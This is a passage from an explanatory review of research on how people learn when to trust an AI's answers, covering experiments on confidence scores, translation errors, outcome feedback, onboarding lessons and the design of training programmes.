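The experiments have other limits. All the participants who received no feedback were students at one American university, nobody earned money for correct answers, and five short conversations are far fewer than a regular user has. The chatbot was also instructed to persuade people of whatever position it was assigned, and unintended mistakes might be easier or harder to catch.

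### Learning what an AI's confidence means

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer. If the score tracks accuracy, it helps users spot likely errors. But if the system is overconfident, users have to learn how often answers with a given score are correct. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether 200 people could learn this in 50 rounds, which took most of them about nine minutes.

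In each round, participants watched dots of two colours move for one second. They then saw the AI's answer as to which colour was more common, with its confidence to the nearest 10%. They said whether the AI was correct or wrong and immediately found out whether they were right. Because there were equal numbers of dots in each colour, participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its errors.

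The AI was right half the time, so knowing its overall reliability did not help people predict when it would be right. Someone who always said "correct" would score 50%, the same as someone who guessed. People in the experiment also stated directly whether they expected the AI to be right, which the lessons on exam questions did not require.

Li and Steyvers gave each participant one of four versions of the AI. The table shows how often people judged it correctly.

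| Version | When the AI was usually right | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Confidence above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Confidence above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for the AI's overconfidence or underconfidence as well as they learned the standard scale. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. Someone who used the best possible cutoff from the beginning could have reached about 97%, so most people found a good but imperfect rule.

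The reversed version was much harder. People began below chance because they took high confidence as a sign that the AI was right. They improved by 27 points on average, but not everyone learned. Li and Steyvers counted anyone who got no more than 60% right over the last 20 rounds as a non-learner. In the reversed version, 44% of people were non-learners, compared with under 15% in each of the others. The group averaged 69% in the last ten rounds, so if the non-learners were at chance, the learners must have averaged about 84%, nearly as good as the people with an ordinary AI.

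About one in eight people who guessed on every round would get more than 60% right by luck, so the cutoff is rough and the true share of non-learners may be a little higher.

### How one error can change a mental model

Li and Steyvers used a mathematical model to describe the learning. It has two quantities that change with experience. Baseline trust, b, is how much a person trusts the AI whatever its confidence. Sensitivity, w, is how strongly they take high confidence as a sign of accuracy. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the person's estimate of the chance that it is right, then

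log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

A person with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the AI's confidence at face value. One with w = 0 ignores it, and one with a negative w treats high confidence as a warning. After each round, the person compares their estimate with the result, g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then adjust both quantities in proportion to the surprise, g − v:

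change in b = α · (g − v)

change in w = α′ · (g − v) · log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α and α′ vary between people, and each can take one value after correct answers and another after errors.

In the reversed version, people started with b and w both at about 0.6. Someone with those values thinks an answer the AI gives with 90% confidence has an 87% chance of being right. Learners adjusted w after an error at an average rate of 0.50, so if that answer is wrong, their w drops from 0.6 to about −0.4. If b stays the same, they give the AI's next 90%-confident answer a 45% chance of being right. Non-learners had a rate of 0.015, so the same error lowers their estimate only from 87% to 86% and gives them little reason to behave differently the next time.

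Li and Steyvers estimated the learning rates from the same answers that they used to sort people into learners and non-learners. A low rate is therefore mostly another way of describing a failure to learn, and it doesn't explain why some people responded to the errors and others didn't.

Despite their label, the non-learners also learned something. Like the learners, they began by taking high confidence as a good sign, but by round 50 their average sensitivity to it was close to zero. On average, they had stopped believing that high confidence meant accuracy but had not come to believe the opposite. This is what one would expect from people who decide that a cue is useless and stop looking at it.

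The conditions were unusually good for learning. Participants had only one cue to consider, it separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and the AI made about 25 errors in nine minutes. They also had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. In contrast, players in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game first had to work out which features mattered, as do most people who use AI at work.

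### Learning to spot bad translations

Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a system whose errors take many forms. Their 45 participants worked with Whisper, an OpenAI program that translated spoken French into English text. For each of 16 passages, participants could listen to the French and read the English before choosing which sentences, if any, to send to a professional for retranslation.

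A second program used the resulting English text to answer a multiple-choice question about the passage. Han and colleagues had a program answer so that participants couldn't rely on general knowledge. If the program answered correctly, the participant earned 12 points, minus an equal share for each sentence they had sent for retranslation. In a four-sentence passage, each retranslation took off 3 points. If the participant missed the error that mattered and the program answered wrongly, the participant lost 6 points.

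The researchers chose 11 passages with an error that led to a wrong answer and 5 without such an error. Accepting every translation would therefore score −6 points, and having every passage retranslated would score zero. If every passage had four sentences, perfect choices would have scored 159. The average score was 45, so participants could recognise some of the errors but were far from knowing the error boundary.

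People with intermediate or fluent French improved their scores over the session. The intermediate group improved the most, perhaps because the fluent group did well from the start. People with only basic French didn't improve, and the gap between their scores and the best possible ones grew. They tended to ask for more and more retranslations, apparently to avoid the penalty.

Requesting more retranslations is reasonable for someone who doesn't know which sentence is wrong, but it makes learning harder. If a person has three sentences retranslated and the program then answers correctly, they still can't tell which of the three had the error, or whether any did. The assembly-line players had a similar problem, since they could never learn from their score that an override was unnecessary.

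Two features of the study make the comparison between language groups less certain. Han and colleagues grouped people partly by their self-reported French and partly by how well they rated the quality of translations in exercises spread through the same session. Someone good at spotting bad translations could move up a group for that reason, which would help explain why the higher groups were better at spotting them. The researchers also don't say whether the order of the passages varied between people. If it didn't, later passages may simply have been easier for anyone who knew some French.

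### Which error cues people picked up

Han and colleagues divided the translation errors into four types and tracked how far people fell short of the best score on each. People improved most on translations that were incomplete or sounded unnatural and on errors caused by noise or similar-sounding words. They improved least on rare words and names, but people with basic or intermediate French already handled this type best, so they had probably expected trouble there from the beginning.

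Participants did worst on the topic-related errors and barely improved, even though they knew that every passage would be about either sport or science. The system did worse on sport, and the researchers had chosen the passages to reflect this, with mostly sport among the bad translations and mostly science among the good ones. Han and colleagues suggest that people had trouble recognising a passage's topic when nothing on the screen named it.

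This may be a real difference between learning in use and onboarding. People can notice a strange sentence without looking for it, but to learn that sport is a problem, they have to think of comparing results by topic across many passages. Mozannar and colleagues' lessons named the topics for learners. People still had to recognise the topic of each new question, though, which was hard in those experiments too. Han and colleagues' participants also saw only 16 passages, which gave them few chances to notice a pattern, so longer use might have taught them more.

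A cue that is easy to notice can be unreliable. A person who has learned to look for awkward English will accept a wrong translation that reads smoothly. In the notes they wrote at the end, participants mentioned unnaturally literal translation most often as a sign of error.

### Transcripts and highlighted errors

A third of the participants also saw a written transcript of the French, produced by the same program as the translation. Another third saw highlights on the parts of the translation that a quality-checking program had marked as wrong.

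| Extra help | Average score | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcript | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Highlighted errors | 38.5 | 70.0% |

The highlights led to the most correct answers and the lowest score. People tended to send away any sentence with a highlight, which caught more of the serious errors but wasted points on harmless ones. Han and colleagues call this overreliance. People relied too much on the highlights and therefore too little on the translation. The checking program had the correct English text to compare with, which an ordinary user's software would not have, so highlights in real use would probably be less accurate.

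The number of correct answers is a poor measure of what people knew about the system, since anyone could have got all 16 right by requesting a retranslation every time. The score is a better measure because it also penalises unnecessary retranslation requests.

Transcripts seemed to help people with intermediate French, who scored an average of 56.7 with them and 30.0 without. A transcript can show that the program misheard a word, which helps a reader who knows the word but didn't catch it in the recording. Fluent speakers scored 54.2 with transcripts and 71.0 without, perhaps because they read instead of listening. People with basic French also scored slightly lower with transcripts. But each average comes from only four to six people, so one or two unusual participants could account for much of the difference. Overall, people with transcripts scored 3 points higher, which is too small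 a difference to mean much in groups of 15.

### How often people revise what they believe

In both the translation study and the confidence experiment, some people learned and others didn't, a split that an average can hide. Biswas and colleagues looked for a similar split in their data. Their participants answered ten grammar, ten travel and ten image questions, with feedback, and estimated the AI's accuracy after each question. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the image questions.

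On average, these estimates moved about half as far as a rational learner's would (0.49, where 1 is the full distance). Two thirds of them didn't change at all, and another 9% changed by less than five points. The estimates that did change moved 0.95 of the full distance on average.

An average of about one half could therefore come from very different groups. Suppose an error should lower everyone's estimate by 6 points, but the average falls by 3. Everyone may have moved by 3 points, or half may have moved by 6 and the rest not at all. In the first case, everyone is learning slowly and would benefit from more experience. In the second, some people are learning as they should and the others need something different.

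The data look more like the second group, but rounding could produce the same pattern. Suppose a person thinks the AI is right 70% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from ten earlier cases. Under the formula for rational updating, one more correct answer should raise their estimate to 72.7%, and one error should lower it to 63.6%. If they round to the nearest 10, they will report 70% after the correct answer and 60% after the error, which hides the first change and exaggerates the second. After nine more cases, an error would lower a 70% estimate only to 66.5%, which they would still report as 70%, so their answers would hardly ever change even if they were updating perfectly.

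Biswas and colleagues tested a version of this idea with a model in which people update their beliefs, underweight the evidence, and then round their answers. The model predicted that 67.2% of estimates would stay the same, compared with 66.7% in the data. But when the researchers looked for the best description of each person's ten estimates on a task, this model fit best for only 30 of 656 sequences, while a model with no change at all fit best for 233. Ten estimates are too few to show which model is right. When the researchers simulated people who followed the rounding model, their method identified it correctly only 4% of the time.

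There is better evidence that some people did fail to learn. Participants whose estimates never changed in all 30 rounds started about as far from the AI's true accuracy as the others did, off by an average of 29.5 percentage points compared with 30.5. By the end of each task, they were still off by 29.5 points, while the others were off by 21.1. Both groups had seen equally surprising results. Rounding might hide a small correction, but these participants needed to correct their estimates by about 30 points on average.

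### Who learns and who doesn't

Biswas and colleagues found few traits that predict who will update their estimates during a task. People whose estimates stayed flat did not differ clearly from the others in knowledge of AI, enjoyment of hard thinking, general trust in automation, or confidence. Failing to update was partly a stable habit, since 42 of the 240 participants had flat estimates in all three tasks and 125 had them in none. The other 73 had flat estimates in one or two tasks, so the same person could respond to evidence about travel but not about grammar.

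The most recent result better predicted whether people would change their estimate. They were more likely to change it when the result was far from what they expected and, among equally surprising results, when the AI had been wrong. They also changed it slightly more often in the first three rounds than later, as a rational learner would, because each new case matters less as experience grows.

Jones and colleagues found that people who reported more enjoyment of hard thinking were somewhat harder for the chatbot to persuade, whereas people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not. But people can resist a chatbot's arguments without learning anything about the chatbot.

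All these measures concern beliefs about how often the AI errs. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, the errors fell at random within each task, so there was no error region smaller than the task. Testing whether people have learned such a region would require asking them about particular cases, as Li and Steyvers did.

### When use can teach

To learn an AI's error patterns during use, people first need to find out whether its answers were right. A programmer who runs code an AI wrote may know within seconds. Advice about diet or savings can take years to prove right or wrong, and a job application may fail for reasons unrelated to the letter the AI drafted. Jones and colleagues point out that some questions, including many about history, never get a decisive answer.

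To learn from feedback when an AI is likely to be wrong, a person has to connect the feedback with something they can see before deciding. Confidence scores worked well in Li and Steyvers' experiment because they were on the screen and predicted the errors, even when the scores were too high. A person using a system whose errors follow no visible pattern could get perfect feedback for months and learn only how often the system is wrong.

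People must also see enough errors to learn from them. The AI in the confidence experiment got half of its answers wrong, and most of the translated passages contained a serious mistake. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, a person would need about 1,250 cases to see the 25 errors that Li and Steyvers' participants saw in 50. If those errors were spread evenly across five regions, the person would see only five in each.

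Finally, the user must be able to recognise an error or the cue that goes with it. People with basic French had the same translations and scoring as everyone else, but apparently learned from the results only to ask for more help. People who know less about a task generally gain more from a good AI but are less able to catch a bad answer. They can learn from outcome feedback that something went wrong, but not what to look for next time unless they know enough to see what was different about that case.

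## Feedback and team performance across 74 studies

Most experiments on people working with AI never tell participants whether the AI's answers were right, so the results mostly describe people who had little chance to learn when to trust it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of such results. It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever partner did better alone.

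The tasks ranged from classifying images to writing code. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations:

g = J · (teams' average score − better partner's average score) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between participants. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples tending to exaggerate differences. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a team that is 2.3 points less accurate than the AI has a g of about −0.23. The average g over 370 comparisons was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.39 to −0.07. When teams were compared with people alone, the average g was 0.64.

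These figures can't be converted into accuracy, partly because g depends on the length of the test. If everyone is 70% accurate, their scores will still vary by chance, by about 12 points in a test of 15 cases and by 2 points in a test of 500. A team 2 points behind the AI would have a g of about −0.17 in the short test and −1 in the long one. Results differed greatly between experiments, and chance explains only about 2% of that variation, so the average is a poor predictor of the result in any one setting.

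### Who was better alone

When people were better than the AI, teams beat both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 on average, but when the AI was better, teams fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on every task. On hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and teams scored 69%. On birds, people alone scored 81% and teams scored 90%.

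But a gap between these averages would appear even if people judged advice equally well in both situations. Suppose one partner is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, their errors are unrelated, and people switch to the AI's answer at the rates found in *Beyond AI advice* (34% when it is right, 20% when it is wrong). If the AI is stronger, the team scores 75.4%, 4.6 points below the AI alone. If the person is stronger, the team scores 80.0%, the same as the person alone. People mostly keep their own answers, which lowers the team's accuracy less when those answers are better. This tendency can't produce the gain of 0.46, so Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation may still be partly right.

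They found that showing people the AI's confidence or its explanations had no significant effect, and suggest that researchers put less effort into both. Berger and colleagues reply that people can't learn how useful an explanation is unless someone tells them whether the AI was right.

### What the experiments let people learn

Berger and colleagues re-examined all 74 papers and recorded what each experiment gave people to learn from. They found that the typical experiment had one session, with no practice and no outcome feedback, and that the median number of cases was 30. The Marvin player needed about 45 rounds to learn the rule, even with feedback after every round.

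Only 10 of the 74 papers included outcome feedback, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. The other seven reported averages over the whole session, which can hide how much people improved.

The shortage extends beyond these papers. Berger and colleagues cite a survey by Lai and colleagues in which six of 124 studies of AI-assisted decisions gave outcome feedback. The original assembly-line game did give feedback, but it came out in 2019, too early for the meta-analysis to include.

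Of the 370 comparisons, 155 came from experiments that offered some practice, but the records don't show whether people practiced with or without the AI. Berger and colleagues' main analysis covers feedback and explanations, so it doesn't estimate the effect of onboarding.

### Studies with feedback and studies without

The re-analysis measures synergy the same way as the original. Each interval in the table has a 95% probability of containing the true average, given the statistical model.

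| Experiments | Comparisons | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Teams did better relative to the stronger partner in the studies with feedback. The estimated difference is 0.34, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.69. (It isn't exactly the gap between −0.17 and 0.12 because each figure is the median of its own distribution.)

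This is weak evidence. Berger and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 2.36, meaning that the results are 2.36 times as likely if feedback is associated with synergy as if it isn't. Someone who started at even odds would end up about 70% sure of an association. The analysis also gives an 84% probability that synergy was higher with feedback. Most of the other 16% lies almost exactly at zero, presumably because the method averages over many models, some of which assume no difference. So feedback may well make no difference, but there is little sign that it lowers synergy.

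The evidence for an association is stronger in studies where the AI explained its answers. The difference in those studies is 0.60, with an interval of 0 to 0.94, and the Bayes factor is 21, which would raise the probability of an association from 50% to about 95%. In studies without explanations, the Bayes factor is 0.59, which slightly favours no association. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check how reliable the AI is.

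That conclusion depends on very few studies, because only four of the ten papers with feedback also had explanations. They covered predictions of reoffending, image labelling, pictures of leaves and livers, and a set of tasks on product reviews and law-school admission questions. Anything else those four had in common could have produced the result. In their 2026 update, which covers mostly newer studies, Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations, but they did not report how studies with and without feedback compared.

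None of the 74 papers randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the comparison is entirely between studies that also differed in other ways. For example, researchers who give feedback might choose tasks that people are better at, and relative skill alone shifts g by about 1. To check for this, Berger and colleagues added each of the original meta-analysis's explanatory factors to their model, and the feedback result kept the same direction in all 12 versions. But they can't rule out differences that nobody recorded, and they call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

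Even if feedback does improve team performance, the reason may not be a better mental model of the AI, since feedback can also make people better at the task. If the AI is the stronger partner, its score stays fixed while the person improves, so the team can catch up with the AI without anyone learning where it errs. Berger and colleagues analyzed case-by-case data from three studies and found that people came to follow a better AI more closely only when they had informative signals. Those people learned something about the AI, but perhaps only its overall reliability.

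### An experiment that varied feedback

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) did randomly assign feedback in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, running the same experiment first with 800 people and then with 711. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each would want a second date. They judged 12 couples alone, then saw an AI's prediction for each and could revise their estimate. Half of the groups learned after each revision what the couple had decided. Some groups also saw a bar chart of the factors behind the AI's predictions, either overall (global) or for that couple (local).

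The AI was more accurate than the participants on average, so seeing its predictions reduced errors in every group. The percentages in the table compare people's errors before and after they saw the AI's prediction, over both runs.

| Feedback | Explanation | Change in error overall | Estimates that improved | Their change in error | Estimates that got worse | Their change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
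| No | None | −14.6% | 57% | −30.7% | 21% | +62.3% |
| No | Global | −17.0% | 59% | −34.1% | 24% | +60.8% |
| No | Local | −15.8% | 59% | −34.5% | 24% | +68.2% |
| Yes | None | −18.5% | 57% | −43.3% | 23% | +71.7% |
| Yes | Global | −22.1% | 58% | −46.7% | 22% | +71.3% |
| Yes | Local | −21.4% | 59% | −44.9% | 22% | +73.9% |

Feedback reduced errors by a further 4 to 6 percentage points. Ahn and colleagues call this reduction modest, and it was statistically significant in the first run but not in the second. The effect on trust was larger and appeared in both runs. People who got feedback moved their estimates further toward the AI's.

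Feedback hardly changed the share of estimates that improved, but it led people to move their estimates further, both when the AI was leading them the right way and when it wasn't. The helpful changes grew more than the harmful ones, so people may have become slightly more selective, but mostly they seem to have followed the AI more on everything. When the AI is more accurate than the person, following it more is enough to reduce errors. This pattern also fits the chatbot experiments, where feedback taught people how far to trust the chatbot overall and led many of them to accept its first mistake.

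When following the AI had made an estimate worse, people who got feedback also tended to follow it less on the next couple, and their next error tended to be larger. They apparently took one bad prediction as a reason to doubt the AI about an unrelated couple. Twelve couples are too few to show which kinds of couple an AI misjudges, so people probably could have learned little else from the feedback.

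Explanations didn't clearly strengthen the effect of feedback in this experiment, although Berger and colleagues' results suggest they should. Feedback cut errors by an extra 3.9 points without explanations and by an extra 5.1 or 5.6 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is evidence against the pattern in the 74 studies but doesn't refute it, because the experiment was short and tested only one kind of explanation, bar charts about speed dating.

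### Practice, score summaries and a hint

In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) varied what people could learn about themselves. Participants watched moving dots and judged whether some were drifting left or right. They were right about 95% of the time on easy displays and only slightly more often than chance on hard ones. They could ask an algorithm for advice, but had to wait one second for it. The algorithm was right 70% of the time on both kinds of display, and all participants knew this.

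The algorithm's errors therefore had no pattern to learn. People needed to know where they themselves were weak, so they could ask for advice on hard displays and ignore it on easy ones. Someone who did this perfectly would be right on about 95% of the easy displays and 70% of the hard ones.

In an experiment with 162 students, half practised only on easy displays and the other half on both easy and hard ones. The students then judged up to 480 displays in six blocks. Half of each group saw a summary of their accuracy on easy and hard displays after every block. Nobody found out during these blocks whether a particular answer was right.

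Practice on hard displays led people to ask for advice on 40% of hard displays, compared with 30% for people without that practice. Both groups asked on only 8% of easy displays. But the two groups were about equally accurate. On hard displays, people were right 67% of the time with advice and 59% without it, so ten more requests per 100 hard displays would add less than one correct answer.

The summaries had no overall effect on requests, but they reduced requests among people who had practised only on easy displays. Liang and colleagues suggest that these people used the summaries to track their own progress instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm. The summaries may also have overstated their ability, because the scores included answers they had given with the algorithm's help.

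Another experiment with 65 students tested a direct hint. Everyone practised on both kinds of display and saw summaries that included the algorithm's accuracy. Before starting, about half also read that they could get 70% of the hard displays right by using the algorithm on them, and each summary reminded them of this. The students given the hint asked for advice on 56% of the hard displays, compared with 47% in the other group, and got 65% of those displays right, compared with 63%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

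People who were given the right rule ignored it on almost half of the displays where it applied. Some said they wanted to compete with the algorithm, and others may have wanted to improve or disliked the wait. They had some room to ignore the rule because the full bonus required a score above 65% on hard displays in only two of the six blocks. Among the 50 people who earned the full bonus, those with the hint exceeded 65% in 4.2 blocks on average, compared with 3.3 for the others, which suggests that the hint helped somewhat.

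Feedback can thus teach people about the AI, themselves, or the task. An ordinary experiment with outcome feedback gives people all of this information at once. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* proposes separating it by giving some people the true answer, others the AI's accuracy, and others feedback on both their own first judgement and the AI's recommendation.

### The same lesson before or during use

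A fair comparison of onboarding with learning during use would give everyone the same lesson, at random either before the first case or partway through. A search found no experiment that gave people the same lessons at different times. One may exist, but the main experiments on onboarding and on learning during use don't include this comparison.

Liang and colleagues' experiment with 162 students comes close to comparing learning before the task with learning during it, although it was not designed to do so. Students who practised on hard displays learned their own accuracy on those displays before starting, and students who saw summaries learned it during the task. The table shows how often each group asked for advice, averaged over easy and hard displays.

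| Practice | No summaries during the task | Summaries during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Easy displays only | 24% | 15% |
| Easy and hard displays | 21% | 27% |

People who got the information only beforehand asked somewhat more often than those who got it only during the task, but people who never got it asked more often than either group. With about 40 people in each group and little difference in accuracy, these results don't favour either time. The information was also about people's own weakness rather than the AI's.

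The closest comparison involving an AI's error regions comes from the 2023 experiments by Mozannar and colleagues. Some people learned the regions in lessons beforehand, while others saw the same regions as recommendations beside each case. Accuracy was higher with the lessons, by 1.2 points on the traffic lights and 4.6 points on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues didn't test whether these differences were significant, but their standard errors give margins of error of about 4 and 5 points, so both differences could be due to chance.

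Even a clear difference would be hard to attribute to timing, because the lessons also gave people practice and feedback. About half of those who took the lessons had also worked with the recommendations before working without them. And nobody told the people who saw only recommendations how their decisions had turned out, so they weren't learning from use the way Marvin's players did.

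## How to design a training phase

Training can combine onboarding with learning during use by teaching people the AI's known errors before they start, then helping them find the rest on the job. Nobody has tested a complete programme of this kind, so each part is supported by separate evidence, some of it limited.

### What to teach

The best error regions to teach are few, large, easy to recognise, and likely to be misjudged without training. Fairly good evidence supports keeping them simple, since players of the Marvin game scored higher when one short rule covered the errors. The argument for choosing errors that contradict learners' expectations is mostly logical, because a lesson can't help people who already do what it recommends.

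Anthis and colleagues found that errors on simple diagrams didn't reduce people's use of an AI tool significantly more than errors on complex ones. They suggest a related explanation, that people rely on a tool more when they are certain what it can do, and become certain from fewer examples when its errors match their expectations. For example, people know what a calculator can do and use it without hesitation, even though it is very unlike a person. If this is right, onboarding should concentrate on errors that people wouldn't expect. However, they proposed the idea after seeing their results and haven't tested it.

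The designer can teach users only about errors that testing has found. Stringham and colleagues point out that if the test data contain no examples of a failure pattern, nobody can discover it or warn users about it.

Clinicians want to know more about an AI than where it fails. For *Hello AI* (2019), Cai, Winter and colleagues at Google interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the AI's strengths and limitations, its point of view (for example, whether it tends to grade cancers severely) and what its makers had designed it to do best. They compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for second opinions. In *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, staff at a Swedish hospital also asked for more basic information, such as what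 the tool is for and which buttons to press. Interviews like these are good evidence of what people want to know, but they can't show which information improves decisions.

*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Google team then tried to write the training materials. Accuracy figures for the AI were of little use to pathologists, who didn't know their own accuracy on the same kinds of case. So the team compared the AI with pathologists and found that it was especially helpful in telling group 1, the mildest grade of cancer, from group 2, which pathologists tended to diagnose too often. The training advised pathologists who were unsure between the two groups to consider the AI's answer carefully if it was group 1.

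The pathologists also asked how the AI did on difficult material, such as crushed tissue. The team couldn't say at first because nobody had labelled the images that way. A designer who wants regions that users will recognise therefore needs to plan the labels early.

Twenty pathologists used the materials in an eight-week study, with a short summary every week. Afterwards, 17 answered questions about the training, and nine of them mentioned the rule.

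| Pathologists | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the rule | 71% | 78% |
| Didn't mention it | 69% | 72% |

People who mentioned the rule gained 7 points from using the AI, and the others gained 3. Both groups did about equally well without the AI, so the first group probably wasn't more skilled. But its members may have paid more attention to the AI in general. Cai and colleagues made the comparison only after seeing who remembered the rule, and they don't claim that the rule caused the difference.

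### A decision, then feedback, then the region

In a good practice case, the learner decides first, then sees the right answer, then learns which region the case belongs to. The evidence is better for practice with feedback than for describing the region. In the traffic-light experiment, people who got only practice and feedback gained more than half as much as people who got the full lessons. Adding a description still takes little effort, and it can point out something people wouldn't notice, such as the topic of a passage.

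It is also worth asking learners how likely the AI is to be right before they see the result. Anthis and colleagues had participants predict whether the AI would succeed or fail each time and paid them 10 cents for each correct prediction. Li and Steyvers' participants made similar judgments and quickly got better at them, though they had only one cue to learn. The answers also give the designer a record of what each learner believes about the AI.

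Practice needs to include errors by the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the AI's credibility. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
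|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

No group saw AI errors in the first 10 mammograms, so it is unclear how much the error-free start contributed to the overreliance. But a designer who picks only training cases the AI gets right creates the same conditions.

### The order of the errors

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the timing of an AI's error affects people's trust in it. Each of 364 people saw 14 images with the AI's verdicts. Some played military operators looking for security risks, and others played social media moderators protecting children. Most people saw one false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point, and the rest saw no errors. The false alarm was either severe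 or mild, as judged by a separate group of 117 people. Everyone then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

Average trust was nearly the same when the error came first (3.11) as when it came last (3.01). Trust was lowest after severe errors at the end, averaging 2.72, compared with 3.35 after mild errors at the end.

The most useful comparison for a trainer is between a severe error at the start and the same error at the end, but Freel and colleagues don't list this among their significant differences. Compared with no error, a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military role and 0.55 points in the social media role. They conclude that timing and severity matter mainly in the military role, but with about 23 people in each of the 16 conditions, the gap between the roles could easily be chance.

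The experiment also can't show how order affects learning. People can't learn a pattern from one error, and Freel and colleagues measured trust once, without recording whether people followed the AI. How much people trust an AI doesn't always match how much they follow its advice. In a student experiment presented through the Berlin University Alliance, people found an AI more trustworthy when its error came early, but they followed its advice to about the same extent either way.

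There is only weak evidence for any particular order of cases. It seems sensible to spread errors through the session and to avoid ending on a shocking one. Ending on a run of successes would be a mistake too, because it could lead people to trust the AI too much. Freel and colleagues also raise this risk. The final case should matter less if the last few cases have the usual mix of successes and errors and a summary of all the results follows.

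Similar cases may be easier to learn from when shown together. Anthis and colleagues showed their diagrams roughly from simplest to most complex, or the reverse, because they expected other orders to hide the pattern, though they didn't test this. A trainer could group similar cases at first and mix them later, since people will see them mixed at work.

### How long to train, and when to repeat it

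It makes more sense to train each person until they pass a test on new cases than to set a fixed number of practice cases, because people differ so much and there is no good evidence for any one number. Most of Li and Steyvers' participants learned to read an AI's confidence in 50 quick rounds, but some never did, and most AI errors are harder to learn.

People also forget. Cruise-control drivers forgot limits they never encountered on the road, and eight of the 17 pathologists didn't mention the main rule despite weekly summaries. One of them said they should have reread the material after a couple of weeks of using the AI. The evidence that knowledge fades is reasonably good, but no experiment covered here compared intervals between refreshers. Google PAIR's *Mental Models*, a guide for designers, suggests a quick study of people who have used a product, but not in the last month or so,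 to see what reminders they need.

After an update, the designer should run the new version on saved cases from every region the training covers, and on a broad set of others. The designer should then tell users which rules still hold, which to drop and what is new. Google PAIR calls this "re-boarding" and recommends it whenever a change is big enough for users to notice. The test results are a better guide to when users need it, because the Marvin experiments are good evidence that an update can hurt a team before users have adjusted to it. Whether retraining prevents this harm is untested.

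### Training that continues into use

Once people start work, they may not learn for weeks whether a decision was right, and by then they may have forgotten what they expected. A written record of each case solves this. It should include the person's first answer, the AI's answer, the final decision, the person's estimate of the AI's chance of being right and, once known, the outcome.

People tend to look into cases where they disagreed with the AI. Checking only those will never reveal the errors they accepted, so someone should also check a random sample of accepted answers. This works better for a team than for one person. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, one person who checks ten has a 40% chance of finding at least one error. Ten people who each check ten and share the results will find about five, which may be enough to suggest a pattern. No study reviewed here tested whether such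 records improve people's mental models, but the Google team found that its knowledge of the AI's quirks was scattered among engineers until it was gathered for the training materials.

People can also test an AI on cases where they already know the answer. Some players did this in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), a study of 21 people playing a form of chess in which a player and an AI share every turn. One picks the type of piece to move, the other picks the move, and the player decides who does which. The AI was Maia, a program trained to predict human moves, including mistakes. Nobody told the players how strong Maia was, but they first played 20 practice turns to get a sense of its strength.

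In the full game, some players used turns with an obvious move to test the AI. One let it choose the piece "to see if it knows" to rescue one under threat. The players could tell at once whether the AI had passed, without outside feedback. In a real game, the player might lose the piece if the AI fails. A doctor can test an AI safely on old cases whose diagnoses are certain.

The study shows that people test the AI, but it didn't measure whether doing so gave them a better mental model of it. Testing with obvious cases also shows only how the AI handles obvious cases. Some players drew strong conclusions from very little evidence. One became much more defensive after an early move that lost a knight, and another became convinced that the AI was playing badly on purpose. A sentence beforehand explaining that Maia makes humanlike mistakes might have prevented this.

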